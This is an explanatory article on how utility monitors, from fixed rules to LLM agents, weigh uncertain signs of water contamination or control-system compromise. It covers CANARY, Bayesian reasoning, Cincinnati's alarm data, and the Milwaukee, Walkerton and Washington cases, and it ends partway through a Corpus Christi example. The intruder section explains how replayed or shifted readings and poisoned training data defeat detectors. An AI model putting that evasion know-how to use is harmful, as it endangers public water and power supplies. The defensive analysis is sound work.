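# How AI monitors should act on uncertain signs of contamination or compromise in shared utilities

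## What monitors in water, power and gas systems watch for, and what they can do

Water, power and gas utilities run software that continuously reads measurements from their networks and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. These monitors range from a single fixed rule, such as an alarm when chlorine drops below a set level, to an agent built on a large language model. They look for ordinary faults, contamination (a harmful substance or organism in the supply) and compromise (unauthorised access to the systems that run the utility, or manipulation of them). Some monitors only report problems, while others can also act on the network.

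Suppose a monitor oversees the water supply to a district of 20,000 people and can close the valve on the main that feeds the district. One sensor measures free chlorine, the disinfectant that protects tap water on its way through the pipes. The level has held near 0.9 milligrams per litre for days, but at three in the morning it falls to 0.6 over twenty minutes. Something that reacts with chlorine may have entered the pipe. Or a pump may have started pushing older water out of a tank, the sensor may be fouled, or an intruder in the control system may have turned down the chlorine dose. All of these could look much the same at that one sensor.

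Closing a water valve cuts off everyone downstream, whereas blocking a bank card by mistake affects one customer. Those cut off include people who would rather have taken the risk, as well as the hospital and fire hydrants on the same pipes. Leaving the valve open exposes everyone downstream to any contaminant in the water. Nobody in the district can opt out of either choice. Power and gas networks are similar because one breaker or gas valve can serve a whole neighbourhood.

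### What the data can show

The instruments in water pipes mostly measure general properties, such as free chlorine, pH, electrical conductivity (a rough guide to dissolved salts) and total organic carbon, rather than testing for particular poisons or germs. Hart and McKenna (2009) explain in *CANARY User's Manual Version 4.1* that many contaminants of concern disturb these properties enough for a sensor to detect. Tanks, pumps, valves, seasons and changing demand disturb them too, so a signal, meaning any observation that suggests contamination or compromise, is indirect evidence.

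Other data fail in different ways, so they are useful as a cross-check. A drop in pressure may indicate a burst main. Customers report changes in taste, smell or colour, and health agencies notice clusters of illness, though by then people have drunk the water. Gas operators rely mainly on measurements of pressure and flow, and power operators on voltage and current.

Evidence of compromise comes instead from logins, network traffic and control commands, including which computer told a pump to stop and whether anyone on shift sent that command. Contamination and compromise can each occur alone. A broken main can let dirt into the water without any intruder, and someone who breaks into the network can copy files for months without affecting the water. The two overlap when someone uses the control system to change the water treatment.

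### How CANARY turns readings into an alarm

CANARY is a free program that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, developed to detect unusual changes in water quality. EPA's *Water Quality Event Detection System Challenge* (2015) compared it with four programs from other developers. CANARY's manual explains its method in full, and the method is a good guide to how detectors of this type work.

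CANARY first puts all its sensors on one scale. It subtracts the mean of a moving window of recent readings from each value and divides the result by the window's standard deviation, σ. The window may be a few hours long in the middle of a network, or a little over a day beside a tank that fills and drains daily. CANARY then predicts the next reading as a weighted average of earlier scaled values, recalculating the weights at every step. If the gap between prediction and measurement, called the residual, exceeds a threshold, typically between 0.5σ and 1.5σ, CANARY marks the reading as an outlier.

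If the prediction in the night-time district is 0.90, the sensor reads 0.80, and σ has recently been 0.05, the residual is 2σ, which is an outlier under any threshold in that range. At a station where water from two sources mixes and σ is 0.15, the same drop is only 0.67σ and could be classed as normal. Another algorithm treats each new set of readings from all the sensors as a point and measures its distance to the nearest point in recent history. This can detect an unusual combination, such as lower chlorine with higher pH, even when neither value is unusual alone.

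CANARY does not sound the alarm for a single outlier, since an air bubble or a data glitch can produce one. It counts the outliers in a second, shorter window and calculates P(X ≤ k), where k is the number of outliers and X follows a binomial distribution, which describes repeated coin tosses. The user chooses the number of readings in the window, the assumed chance that any single reading is an outlier, and the probability at which the alarm sounds. With twelve readings two minutes apart, a chance of one half, and an alarm level of 90 per cent, seven outliers give 81 per cent and eight give 93. The eighth therefore triggers the alarm, about a quarter of an hour after the first at the earliest. In Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia’s CANARY software protects water utilities from terrorist attacks and contaminants*, Sean McKenna, who led the development, put the usual delay at 20 to 40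 minutes after a contaminant reaches the first sensor. Many utilities at the time still sent someone out once a week to take samples.

A sample message in the manual reads "an event was detected with 93% Probability". In the example above, 93 per cent is the chance that a fair coin, tossed twelve times, comes up heads eight times or fewer. It measures how unusual the run of outliers is. It is easy to misread as the probability that the water is contaminated, but the calculation does not include how often contamination happens. Hart and McKenna define an event simply as a period in which the water has unexpected characteristics.

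CANARY also ends the alarm by itself. If the unusual readings last for a set time, such as an hour, it treats the new level as normal, on the assumption that operators have by then found the cause or started looking for it. If they have done neither, they could mistake the end of the alarm for an all-clear.

Much of the later work on CANARY aimed to reduce false alarms. Engineers can store the curves that routine operations leave in the data, and when a new event closely resembles one of them, the program logs a known pattern and sounds no alarm. Sandia National Laboratories' *CANARY Webinar* (2009) presents a test in which this cut the number of alarms over 72 days from 65 to 14. But if real contamination produced a curve like that of a familiar pump start, the program would presumably log it as a pump start and sound no alarm.

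Data from pumps and tanks can also help reduce false alarms. Hart, McKenna and colleagues (2010), in *Combining Water Quality & Operational Data for Improved Event Detection*, suppressed alarms for a few time steps after the operating data showed a change. At one test site, false alarms fell from one a day to two a week. When the researchers added simulated events at the greatest strength they tried, the detector caught 24 of 25 sharp changes but only 15 of 25 gradual ones. They also found a weakness in the simplest version, which relies on a direct signal such as whether a pump is on. Someone who has broken into the control system can fake that signal to suppress the contamination alarm, and a monitor that treats contamination and compromise as unrelated problems would miss this. Values calculated from tank levels or pressure are much harder to forge.

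Few historical records contain a known contamination event, so utility engineers usually tune such a detector on uneventful data, where they can count false alarms but not missed events. To estimate misses, they have to add simulated events to the data. EPA's *CANARY-EDS* code page now marks the program as no longer maintained, but researchers still use it. *An open-source workflow for identifying hydrodynamic water quality events in rivers*, from 2025, applies it to river sensors.

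### Detecting an event and deciding what to do

At any moment, there are four possible outcomes, depending on whether a harmful event is under way and whether the monitor has raised an alarm.

| | Harmful event | No harmful event |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Correct alarm | False alarm |
| No alarm | Missed event | Correct silence |

An alarm that somebody dismisses during a real event also counts as a missed event. A false alarm isn't always a malfunction. If starting a pump changed the water, CANARY correctly detected unusual water, but the alarm was still false because the change was harmless.

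The four outcomes are far from equally common. A sensor that reports every two minutes gives the monitor 720 chances a day to be wrong, while harmful events may be years apart. The base rate is how often these events occur, before taking any signal into account. The predictive value is the share of alarms that turn out to be real, and whoever responds to an alarm needs this figure more than the detection rate. A monitor that raises fifty alarms in a year, one of them real, has a predictive value of 2 per cent, even if it has never missed an event.

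Detection means estimating what is probably happening in the pipe. Deciding what to do about the valve also depends on the consequences of each action if the alarm is false, the consequences of delay if it is real, and the other options available, from a second sample to a full shut-off (any action that stops service to some or all customers). CANARY only detects. It sends its alarm to the control system, and a person decides how to respond. The monitor in the night-time example has both jobs, and it could be good at one and bad at the other.

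### Fixed rules, learned detectors and agents

In 2009, most utilities relied on set points, according to Sandia National Laboratories. These are fixed upper and lower limits that trigger an alarm when a reading crosses one. Set points are cheap, and anyone can check why one went off, but they miss changes that stay within the limits. With a lower limit of 0.5, the fall from 0.9 to 0.6 would raise no alarm. Singapore's water authority had depended on preset limits for three measurements. Its technology director, Harry Seah, praised CANARY because it could detect changes in their pattern while every value was still within its limits.

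A learned detector uses data to estimate what is normal. CANARY does this only in part, since it keeps re-estimating its weights but engineers choose the windows and thresholds. Machine-learning models learn more from the data, including complicated relationships that nobody has written down. They can lose accuracy when the network no longer resembles the training data, and it is harder to inspect how they reach a result.

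A language model can read text that the other two cannot, such as maintenance logs, call transcripts and emergency plans. An agent is software that uses such a model, or other AI, to plan and carry out steps. In the district with the falling chlorine, an agent might check whether a pump had just started, search the night's customer calls, draft a work order for a sample and, if it had permission, close the valve. It might also misread a log entry and act on the mistake. *Agentic AI In The Water Sector* (Dhanasekar and Moskovitz, 2026) gives the example of an agent that misinterprets sensor data as firefighters' demand and opens a valve that drains a tank.

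In December 2025, the American and Australian cyber-security agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) and seven partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. According to this guidance, predictive models typically work close to the equipment, on data from sensors and controllers, while language models typically work in the business network, perhaps on data that the utility exports from the control side. The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for such equipment, and they advise utilities to limit active control by any AI without a person involved.

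### What utilities let AI do at present

Practice in 2026 mostly matches that advice, and in water it is more cautious than the talk at conferences. Water Online (2026) lists leak detection, energy optimisation and predictive maintenance as uses already in service. Dhanasekar and Moskovitz describe a Swedish utility, VA SYD, whose software ranks suspected leaks so crews know where to look first. A pilot at the American utility WSSC Water will turn treatment-plant data into information for operators (Water Finance & Management, *Research team awarded grant to test AI tools at WSSC Water*).

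Agents are less advanced. In March 2026 the Water Research Foundation's *Evaluating Scalability, Reproducibility, and Impact of GenAI and Agentic AI* described utilities as "just beginning to pilot specific use cases" and called it too early for a full study of whether one utility's agent would work at another. Dhanasekar and Moskovitz want a person to approve each action at first. They suggest an agent might later act alone within narrow bounds, such as changing a chemical dose by up to 10 per cent. Their proposal stops well short of letting an agent close a district's valve on its own.

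In a late 2025 survey by the American Water Works Association (AWWA), the industry's professional body, 56 per cent of respondents expected some benefit from generative AI, but 49 per cent had no policy on AI use, according to AWWA's *Infrastructure replacement, financing remain top challenges for water industry* (2026).

Power companies have gone somewhat further. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025) reports that grid operators already use AI to monitor transmission lines and isolate faults, but adds that high-consequence actions such as autonomous protection may need fallback and manual modes. EPRI (2026), the American electricity industry's research institute, has built a language-model tool that answers control-room operators' questions about grid alarms in plain English, helps them find the critical ones and, since this year, suggests basic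 actions. The tool keeps operational data separate from the language model, which EPRI presents as a guard against invented answers.

None of these examples involves a language model cutting off supply on suspicion. Utilities already use equipment that acts without human approval, but much of it is older and simpler than a language model, such as protective relays that trip breakers and safety controllers that stop pumps at preset limits.

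## How much an alarm proves

An alarm raises the probability that a harmful event is happening. The size of the increase depends on how much more often the monitor raises that alarm during harmful events than at other times. The resulting probability also depends on the base rate of such events. Bayes' rule combines the two, and it is simplest in odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 1 in 100 is odds of 1 to 99.

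odds after the alarm = odds before the alarm × P(alarm | harmful event) ÷ P(alarm | no harmful event)

The bar means "given". Dividing the first probability by the second gives the likelihood ratio, which measures the strength of the evidence. If the ratio is 1, the alarm is equally likely with or without an event, so operators learn nothing from it. If it is 100, the alarm multiplies the odds of an event by 100.

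Strong evidence can still leave a rare event improbable. Dawsey, Minsker and VanBlaricum (2006), in *Bayesian Belief Networks to Integrate Monitoring Evidence of Water Distribution System Contamination*, give the example of a sensor that takes 10,000 measurements where the chance of contamination is 0.01 per cent. If the sensor wrongly reports contamination 0.3 per cent of the time, it will produce 30 false detections and one true one. The odds of contamination start at 1 to 9,999, and a detection multiplies them by about 333, which brings them to about 1 to 30. Likewise, when network attacks are rare, harmless traffic can make up most of what an intrusion detector flags (*Reconstructing False Alarm and Detection Rates in Quantum Machine Learning*, 2026).

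### The Cincinnati pilot

EPA's *Water Security Initiative* (2014) provides an unusually complete record of one utility's alarms. It uses data from January 2008 to June 2010 to evaluate a warning system that covered about 760,000 customers in Cincinnati, Ohio.

The system had four surveillance components. Fifteen stations in the pipe network measured chlorine, organic carbon and other properties, and CANARY analysed the readings. Door contacts, motion sensors and cameras monitored the sites where an intruder could reach treated water. Another program counted customer complaints, and the health component tracked emergency calls, ambulance records, calls to a poison centre and hospital admissions.

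EPA called an alert valid if staff traced it to a genuine anomaly in the water or in public health, and invalid otherwise. Invalid alerts averaged 152 a month while engineers were tuning the system and 69 a month afterwards. Of the 84 valid alerts over the whole period, staff traced 23 to unusual pumping or valve settings and another 23 to illness unrelated to the water, such as seasonal allergies and H1N1 influenza. There was no deliberate or accidental contamination of the supply, so all 84 valid alerts were also false alarms.

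With no real incident to study, EPA built a computer model of the system and simulated 2,015 incidents with 17 contaminants. The simulated system detected 98 per cent of them. But the first alert came from illness in 742 cases and from complaints in 547, so in about two thirds of the detected incidents people had already used the water. The sensors were first in only 257. A companion volume of EPA's *Water Security Initiative* (2014), which covers only the sensors, explains that contaminated water reached a station at a detectable concentration in only 737 of the simulations.

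As evidence accumulates, staff move an incident through three levels of confidence: possible, credible and confirmed. In simulated attacks on the pipe network, the median times to reach these levels were 5.5 hours, just under 6.5 hours and just under 9.5 hours after the contaminant entered. For contaminants with a taste or smell, complaints cut these times to about one, two and three hours. Where symptoms took a day or more to appear, the median time to "confirmed" was over 28 hours, and about half of the incidents that reached "possible" were never confirmed.

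The simulated response saved many lives, mostly because the utility told people not to use the water. In one release of a biological agent, deaths fell from more than 1,600 to 20. With a fast-acting poison, they fell only from about 1,750 to 750, because many people had drunk it before the warning. In a few runs the response made things worse, because holding contaminated water in one area kept its concentration high there. EPA took some of the response times from drills. The participants knew they were in a drill, so they may have acted more boldly than they would during normal operations.

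### What one alert is worth, and what several are worth

Suppose that one real contamination incident occurs in 20 years. This rate is a guess, and 20 years is the lifetime that EPA assumed when it estimated the system's cost. At 69 invalid alerts a month, the system would produce 69 × 240 = 16,560 of them in that time. If it also catches the real incident, the chance that any given alert is real is about 1 in 16,600. The odds of contamination in a given hour start at about 1 in 175,000, and because a false alert arrives in roughly one hour out of ten, an alert raises those odds only about tenfold.

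Several components alerting together should be much stronger evidence. Sensors, complaints and health data alerted together once in the 30 months, and it was a false alarm. At that rate, there would be eight false clusters in 20 years. EPA reports that three or more components alerted in half of the simulated incidents, so one real incident in 20 years would produce 0.5 real clusters on average. The chance that a cluster is real is therefore about 6 per cent (0.5 out of 8.5), nearly a thousand times the figure for a single alert.

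That 6 per cent is probably too high, because EPA's "half" appears to count sampling and laboratory results as components, and those arrive only after someone has started investigating. Sensors, complaints and health data all alerted in 71 of the 1,590 simulated attacks on the pipe network. Even if all 425 other attacks, on guarded sites, had set off three surveillance components, the total would be a quarter of the simulations rather than half. When the same components are counted for real attacks and false alarms, such a cluster is real about 0.6 per cent of the time.

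| Signal | False occurrences in 20 years | Share of simulated incidents | Chance that it is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any single alert | 16,560 | taken as 100% | 1 in 16,600 |
| Sensor alert, then a health alert 8 hours to 4 days later | 3,296 | 11% | 1 in 31,000 |
| Complaint alert, then a health alert 50 to 134 minutes later | 40 | 20% | 1 in 200 |
| Sensors, complaints and health | 8 | 4.5% | 1 in 180 |
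| The same, using EPA's "half" | 8 | 50% | 1 in 17 |

The pair of alerts in the second row proves less than a single alert. A slow-acting germ could well trigger a sensor days before patients reach hospitals, so investigators have to allow a window of several days. Unrelated alerts often coincide in that time, and EPA counted 412 such pairs. The complaint and health pair proves far more, mainly because its window is under an hour and a half.

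All these figures scale with the assumed base rate. Thirty months without an incident are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a rate of up to about one incident every ten months. Even at that rate, a single alert would be real only about once in 700 times, so the conclusion about single alerts is safe. The cluster figures are much less certain. One false cluster in 30 months is compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from one a century to two a year, so the 6 per cent figure could be anywhere from 1 to 70 per cent. The estimates also assume that a real incident would look like the simulated ones and that false alarms will continue at the same rate.

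EPA concluded that a cluster of valid alerts from several components is probably due to a real water-quality problem. That seems right, but staff can't tell whether an alert is valid until they investigate it, and a real problem can be a harmless surge of chlorine.

### Why corroboration needs independent sources

It is tempting to multiply the likelihood ratios of two signals together. That works only if the signals fail independently. In general, the second signal contributes this ratio:

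P(second signal | first signal, harmful event) ÷ P(second signal | first signal, no harmful event)

Two sensors might each detect 97 per cent of contamination events and raise a false alarm 5 per cent of the time. An alarm from either has a likelihood ratio of about 19. If their errors are independent, alarms from both multiply the odds of contamination by about 376. But most false alarms might come from one pump that pushes old water past both sensors. In that case, when the first sensor gives a false alarm, the second almost certainly will too. The second alarm then has a likelihood ratio close to 1, and the two together are only slightly stronger evidence than the first alone.

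On the evening of 9 February 2010, a change at Cincinnati's main treatment plant raised chlorine from 0.77 to 1.95 milligrams per litre for about an hour and a half. As that water travelled through the network, six of the fifteen monitoring stations recorded the increase. The investigator checked the plant's data and quickly found the cause. Anyone who had treated the six readings as separate evidence of contamination would have been very confident and wrong, because all six came from the same change at the plant.

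Dawsey and colleagues built this kind of reasoning into a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows lead from causes to effects and a table gives the probability of each effect under each combination of causes. Their example is an invented campus with three sensors, A, B and C. The possible causes are a contaminant released in one of several areas and an "operation change", such as flushing or starting a pump. The effects are the sensor results and the entry in the operations log. The researchers used about 80,000 simulations of contaminant releases to estimate the chance that each sensor would respond. They assumed that an operation change had a 70 per cent chance of triggering sensor A and a 5 per cent chance of triggering each of the others.

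They gave every cause a starting probability of 0.01 per cent and worked through three cases:

- Sensor A is positive, B and C are negative, and the log shows an operation change. The probability of an operation change rises to 3.9 per cent, while a release in the area upstream of A and C reaches only 0.05 per cent.
- A and C are positive, B is negative, and the log shows no change. A release upstream of A and C rises to 2 per cent.
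- B and C are positive, A is negative, and the log does show a change. Contamination rises to 3.4 per cent and an operation change to only 0.4, because a change would probably have triggered A.

The third case is the most useful because a rule that silences alarms after every logged pump start would have silenced that alarm too. The network instead accounts for which sensors the pump start should have affected.

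The researchers judge each case by how many times the probability has risen, and they call the second a true detection because the rise is 201-fold. But the final probability is still 2 per cent. They had some reason to look at the change instead, because they had picked the starting values arbitrarily. The change is enough for ranking explanations, but someone deciding whether to close a valve needs the final probability, which requires a roughly correct base rate.

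Correlation also makes thresholds harder to set. If ten independent sensors each have a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. Sensors on the same network are not independent, so this formula gives the wrong answer. In simulations, *A Multivariate Statistical Framework for Detection, Classification and Pre-localization of Anomalies* (2025) found that checking each sensor separately produced far more false alarms than the intended 5 per cent. A standard correction for multiple tests pushed the rate below 5 per cent and made the detector less sensitive. The paper's preferred method measures how far all the readings together depart from their usual pattern, including their usual correlations, so engineers can set the overall false-alarm rate directly.

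### Where false alarms come from

Of the 3,417 invalid alerts in Cincinnati, 47 per cent came from faulty equipment, 41 per cent from normal variation in the data, and 12 per cent from mistakes in procedure. The causes differed a lot between components. Most false intrusion alarms came from radio interference and other equipment problems, but some came from employees who had not told security they were entering a site, or from contractors who had propped a door open. Nearly all the false complaint and health alerts came from normal variation in the number of calls.

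Equipment caused 55 per cent of the water-quality sensors' false alarms, and normal variation caused most of the rest. Chemical sensors are particularly troublesome because their baselines drift. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026), for example, left the chemical analysers in one water benchmark out of its training data after finding shifts of 18 standard deviations between records. Excluding them may be sensible for detecting intruders, but these instruments are the most likely to respond to a contaminant.

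Real but harmless changes in the water, such as those from flushing, repairs or a new chemical dose, cause other false alarms. In streams, the usual cause is rain. Burkhardt, Sahoo and colleagues (2022) used CANARY to look for illegal discharges into urban streams and filtered out the pattern typical of rain, in which water level and cloudiness rise while conductivity falls. At two sites, 28 and 34 per cent of the remaining alarms were false. These rates are much lower than Cincinnati's, but the researchers counted an alarm as true if the readings changed in a suspicious way, without establishing the cause. In power substation testbeds, *Cyber Attacks Detection, Prevention, and Source Localization in Digital Substation Communication* (2025) found that false positives during normal operation came mainly from messages that arrived more than 3 milliseconds late.

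Maintenance can fix much of the false-alarm problem. EPA reports that the Cincinnati sensors produced 154 alerts in the first month and 19 in the last, after engineers had improved the instruments and adjusted CANARY. Halving the false-alarm rate doubles the likelihood ratio of every alarm if the detection rate stays the same. Some of the tuning delayed alarms, because at the most variable stations CANARY waited for a longer run of unusual readings.

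### How learned detectors do on real data

A detector that learns from data might tell a pump start from a poison better than CANARY can, but there is little evidence yet from working utilities. Urbanovičs, Rubulis and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges of Data Classification for Machine Learning Algorithms*, still describe full-scale machine learning for drinking-water quality as a future prospect, and most published tests use simulators, testbeds or real records with artificial events added.

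Detectors that do well on a simulator can do much worse on a real plant. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) compared 11 detectors on a simulated chemical process and on recordings from a real sodium test loop, with the same kinds of artificial attack added to both. Each detector had to stay within a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, or about three false alarms a day at one decision every 30 seconds. On the simulator, neural networks flagged at least 89 per cent of the altered readings for two of the seven attacks. On the real plant, they flagged no more than 12 per cent for any of the nine attacks, while older statistical methods flagged all the altered readings for seven of them. A test loop is not a utility, and the drop may not be entirely due to the simulator because the two processes differ in other ways, but it is still a good reason to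 distrust detection rates from simulated data.

Other recent results look weak once converted into likelihood ratios. In *Data4Cyber* (2026), a dataset of attacks on power-distribution systems, the detectors that caught nearly every attack also flagged 63 to 64 per cent of normal records, so an alarm from one of them multiplies the odds of an attack by only about 1.6. A detector that used knowledge of the physical process flagged 11 per cent of normal records, but it caught fewer attacks. *Evaluating Near-Perfect Accuracy Claims in Machine-Learning-Based Leak Detection for Two-Phase Pipelines* (2026) retested a leak detector under flow conditions that were absent from its training data. The detector raised false alarms in 34.1 per cent of leak-free periods and missed 10.2 per cent of leaks, so an alarm multiplies the odds of a leak by about 2.6. The test used a six-metre laboratory rig, so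 the exact numbers will not carry over to a real pipeline.

*Verifiable abstention makes AI leak diagnosis accountable in urban water distribution networks* (2026) took 194 leaks from a Chinese utility's 2025 repair register and simulated the pressure signal each would have produced. Most of the leaks were too small for pressure sensors, with a median signal of 0.002 metres of pressure against noise of 0.15. The AI system, which abstains when its evidence is poor, sent a crew to dig for only five of the leaks and chose the right place for three. It also sent a crew in one of 50 controls without a leak. These two rates are so close that a decision to dig was almost no evidence of a leak in this test, although the numbers are tiny and a stricter setting rejected the false alarm.

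*AquaFusionNet* (2025), which combines microscope images with sensor readings, has the best field result. In a six-month trial at seven water sites, laboratory tests confirmed all but 2.3 per cent of its high-risk alerts, and it missed 1.1 per cent of the contamination that the laboratory found. Direct images of microbes are presumably better evidence than a change in chlorine, but the high base rate of contamination must also have helped. A miss rate of 1.1 per cent implies something like 90 or more confirmed contamination events in half a year, and some of the sites were river intakes. In a treated supply with one event in 20 years, a far smaller share of the same system's alerts would be correct unless its false alarms were also extremely rare.

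### When an intruder can change the evidence

We have so far assumed that false alarms are accidental. But an intruder in the control system can choose what the monitor receives, and so can suppress a genuine alarm or provoke a false one. P(alarm | harmful event) then depends on what the intruder wants.

Suppressed alarms make a detector's silence less reassuring. If a detector catches 95 per cent of contamination events and seldom raises false alarms, silence cuts the odds of contamination about 20-fold. If someone also feeds it normal-looking readings in one contamination event in ten, silence accompanies 14.5 per cent of events instead of 5, and it cuts the odds only about sevenfold. The loss is greater for better detectors. It would be smaller for Cincinnati's sensors, which missed about two thirds of the simulated incidents even with untampered data.

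In BATADAL, a standard benchmark of attacks on a water network, most of the attacks hide their effects by replaying old readings or shifting current ones, as *PIA* (2026) describes. In Blakely's comparison, the best detector in every family flagged none of the replayed readings, on the simulator or the real plant, at three false alarms a day. Replayed readings are real data from another time, so there may be nothing odd about them. Some detectors also miss crude falsifications, such as a frozen sensor. It varies less than a healthy one, and a detector that used only rates of change rated it as less suspicious than normal. Detectors that used levels caught the same fault almost perfectly, which is a practical reason to combine methods that measure different things.

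Falsifying many related readings consistently is harder than falsifying one, because flow, pressure and tank levels constrain one another. In *Data4Cyber*, the attacks that affected several parts of the process left clearer physical contradictions. Comparing readings can expose tampering only while some of them are still genuine.

An intruder might also tamper with a detector's training data. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) reports tests of 11 detectors on a water-treatment benchmark, with 1 to 10 per cent of their training data corrupted. Some suffered much more than others, and their performance on clean data did not predict which. A detector that performed well before an intrusion may therefore perform poorly once its training data has been corrupted.

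Provoked alarms are the opposite problem. Suppose that in 20 years a very specific alarm occurs once because of contamination and once by accident, so that it is real half the time. If intruders also fake it four times in that period, perhaps to make the utility shut off water to its own customers, only one in six of these alarms indicates contamination. But five in six indicate that something is seriously wrong, because faking the alarm is itself a compromise. A monitor that checks only for contamination will tend to file the faked alarms as false and overlook the intruder.

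Corroboration has to come from a source the intruder cannot reach. Two sensors that report through the same compromised server count as one source, even if they are miles apart and have never failed together. A technician with a handheld chlorine meter is a separate source, and so are customers who call to say the water smells odd. But sending a technician takes time, and in EPA's drills and exercises, a full investigation of a water-quality alert took between two and just over three hours.

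## The harm of a missed threat and the harm of a needless shut-off

An investigation can take hours, and the utility must decide whether to keep the water on while it runs. Either choice can turn out badly without having been a mistake. Suppose two sensors in one district show falling chlorine, a dozen customers report a chemical smell, and the operator warns everyone not to drink the water. If tests then find nothing wrong, the warning was unnecessary but reasonable on the evidence. Closing the valve because of one sensor, when a glance at the pump log would have explained the reading, is a needless shut-off because the evidence never justified it. Similarly, missing a real threat is a mistake if operators ignored good evidence, but not if they had none.

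### Late warnings in Milwaukee and Walkerton

In spring 1993, *Cryptosporidium*, a parasite that causes watery diarrhoea and survives normal chlorination, got through the filters at one of Milwaukee's two water-treatment plants. *A massive outbreak in Milwaukee of cryptosporidium infection* (Mac Kenzie, Hoxie and colleagues, 1994) reports that the plant's treated water became much cloudier from 23 March. The city did not tell residents to boil their water until the evening of 7 April, fifteen days later, and it shut the plant on 9 April. An estimated 403,000 people fell ill.

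Cloudiness, or turbidity, had been a poor guide to danger until then. *Cryptosporidium in Milwaukee's water supply caused widespread illness* (Infectious Disease News, 2012) reports that both plants had occasionally produced cloudy water without any known illness, and that the water met national standards throughout the outbreak. Water officials thought of turbidity as a matter of appearance. Around 5 April, the health department began receiving calls about sick residents, and on 7 April investigators learned that laboratories had found *Cryptosporidium* in eight patients. Nobody had yet found it in the water, and some epidemiologists were reluctant to issue a warning on so little evidence. The mayor asked one of them whether he would drink the water, and when the epidemiologist said no, the mayor announced the boil notice that night. Blocks of ice that a local company had frozen during the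 outbreak later proved that *Cryptosporidium* had been in the water.

A health department that waits for patients to appear learns about contaminated water most of a week after people drank it. Naumova, Egorov and colleagues (2003), in *The Elderly and Waterborne Cryptosporidium Infection*, found that older people's hospital visits rose five to six days after the water turned cloudy, with a second peak at 13 days. By the time the first patients appear, other people have been drinking the water for days, and many of them will fall ill whatever the utility does next.

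Corso, Kramer and colleagues (2003), in *Costs of Illness in the 1993 Waterborne Cryptosporidium Outbreak, Milwaukee, Wisconsin*, put the cost of the illness at $96.2 million in 1993 prices, about two thirds of it in lost productivity. The average was $239 a person, but the burden was very uneven. About 4,400 people were hospitalized, and people with weakened immune systems accounted for two thirds of the admissions. The total leaves out deaths, pain, lawsuits, bottled water and the investigation itself, so the true cost was higher. Hoxie, Davis and colleagues (1997), in *Cryptosporidiosis-associated mortality following a massive waterborne outbreak in Milwaukee, Wisconsin*, found the disease on 54 death certificates in the two years after the outbreak, compared with four in the two years before. Corso and colleagues cite an estimate of 69 deaths, mainly among people with AIDS.

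Milwaukee's operators had a signal and misread it. In Walkerton, a Canadian town of 4,800 people, the operators failed to collect the most useful signal, and their manager hid another. O'Connor (2002), in *Report of the Walkerton Inquiry*, concluded that bacteria from cattle manure entered a shallow well after heavy rain, on or shortly after 12 May 2000. He reconstructed the following days:

- On 13 and 14 May, the foreman wrote invented chlorine readings in the log instead of measuring. A real measurement would almost certainly have shown that the contamination had used up the chlorine.
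- On 17 May, a laboratory told the general manager that water samples contained the bacterium *E. coli*.
- On 18 May, two children were in hospital and 20 were absent from one school.
- On 19 May, health officials asked the manager about the water, and he replied that he thought it was "okay".
- On 21 May, a hospital laboratory confirmed a dangerous strain of *E. coli* in a patient, and health officials told the town to boil its water.

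Seven people died and more than 2,300 fell ill, including 27 who developed a complication that can cause kidney failure. O'Connor estimated that an honest answer on 19 May would have prompted a warning that day and prevented 300 to 400 illnesses, only about a sixth of the total. Most of the victims had probably drunk the water before anyone outside the utility had reason to worry, so the missing chlorine readings mattered a great deal.

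O'Connor also concluded that continuous chlorine and turbidity monitors would have prevented the outbreak. He assumed they would have had an alarm and probably an automatic shut-off, because nobody staffed the well around the clock and the town had two others. Shutting off one of three wells is much less drastic than closing the only main into a district, since a false alarm need not leave anyone without water. The backup has to be safe, though, and one of Walkerton's other wells ran without a chlorinator for part of that month.

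The Walkerton Inquiry's *The Role of the Public Health Authorities* defends the health officials for taking two days to issue their warning. This strain of *E. coli* usually spreads through food, the officials knew of no *E. coli* outbreak from a treated water supply in North America, and the manager had repeatedly reassured them. An unwarranted warning would have caused social and economic harm, and might have made people less likely to believe the next one. But the inquiry faulted officials for telling worried callers that the water was safe. They should have said that they had not found the source and had not ruled out the water. One care home had already switched to boiled or bottled water because it suspected the supply. Admitting the uncertainty would have done the officials little harm and would have let other people make the same choice.

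### The same signal in Washington

In December 1993, eight months after the Milwaukee outbreak, filters began to fail at the plant that supplied Washington, D.C. Turbidity reached 9.0 units, more than five times Milwaukee's peak of 1.7. Two days after the trouble began, officials told residents to boil their water.

CDC's *Assessment of Inadequately Filtered Public Drinking Water* reports that the American public-health agency and the city then looked for illness in a telephone survey and in the records of emergency departments, nursing homes and laboratories, and found no clear increase. In the survey, 2.8 per cent of people reported diarrhoea in the two weeks before the failure and 3.5 per cent in the period after it, a difference that chance could easily explain. The agency's explanation is that the river water probably contained few or no *Cryptosporidium* when the filters failed.

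The survey would probably have missed an outbreak of fewer than 12,000 cases, or 2 per cent of the city's population. The quick warning may also have protected some people. Even so, Washington had no outbreak on the scale of Milwaukee's, although its water was much cloudier. An engineer who tuned a monitor on only one city's data would conclude either that very cloudy water is harmless (Washington) or that slightly cloudy water makes hundreds of thousands of people ill (Milwaukee).

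### Warnings about threats that nobody confirmed

On the afternoon of 14 December 2016, the Texas environmental regulator, TCEQ, learned that an industrial chemical might have flowed backwards into the water pipes of Corpus Christi, a city of more than 300,000 people. The suspected contaminant was an asphalt emulsifier mixed with hydrochloric acid, in an unknown amount. By 10:30 that night, customers had been told not to use the water, even for washing. Officials then relaxed the restrictions area by area and lifted the last of them on 18 December.

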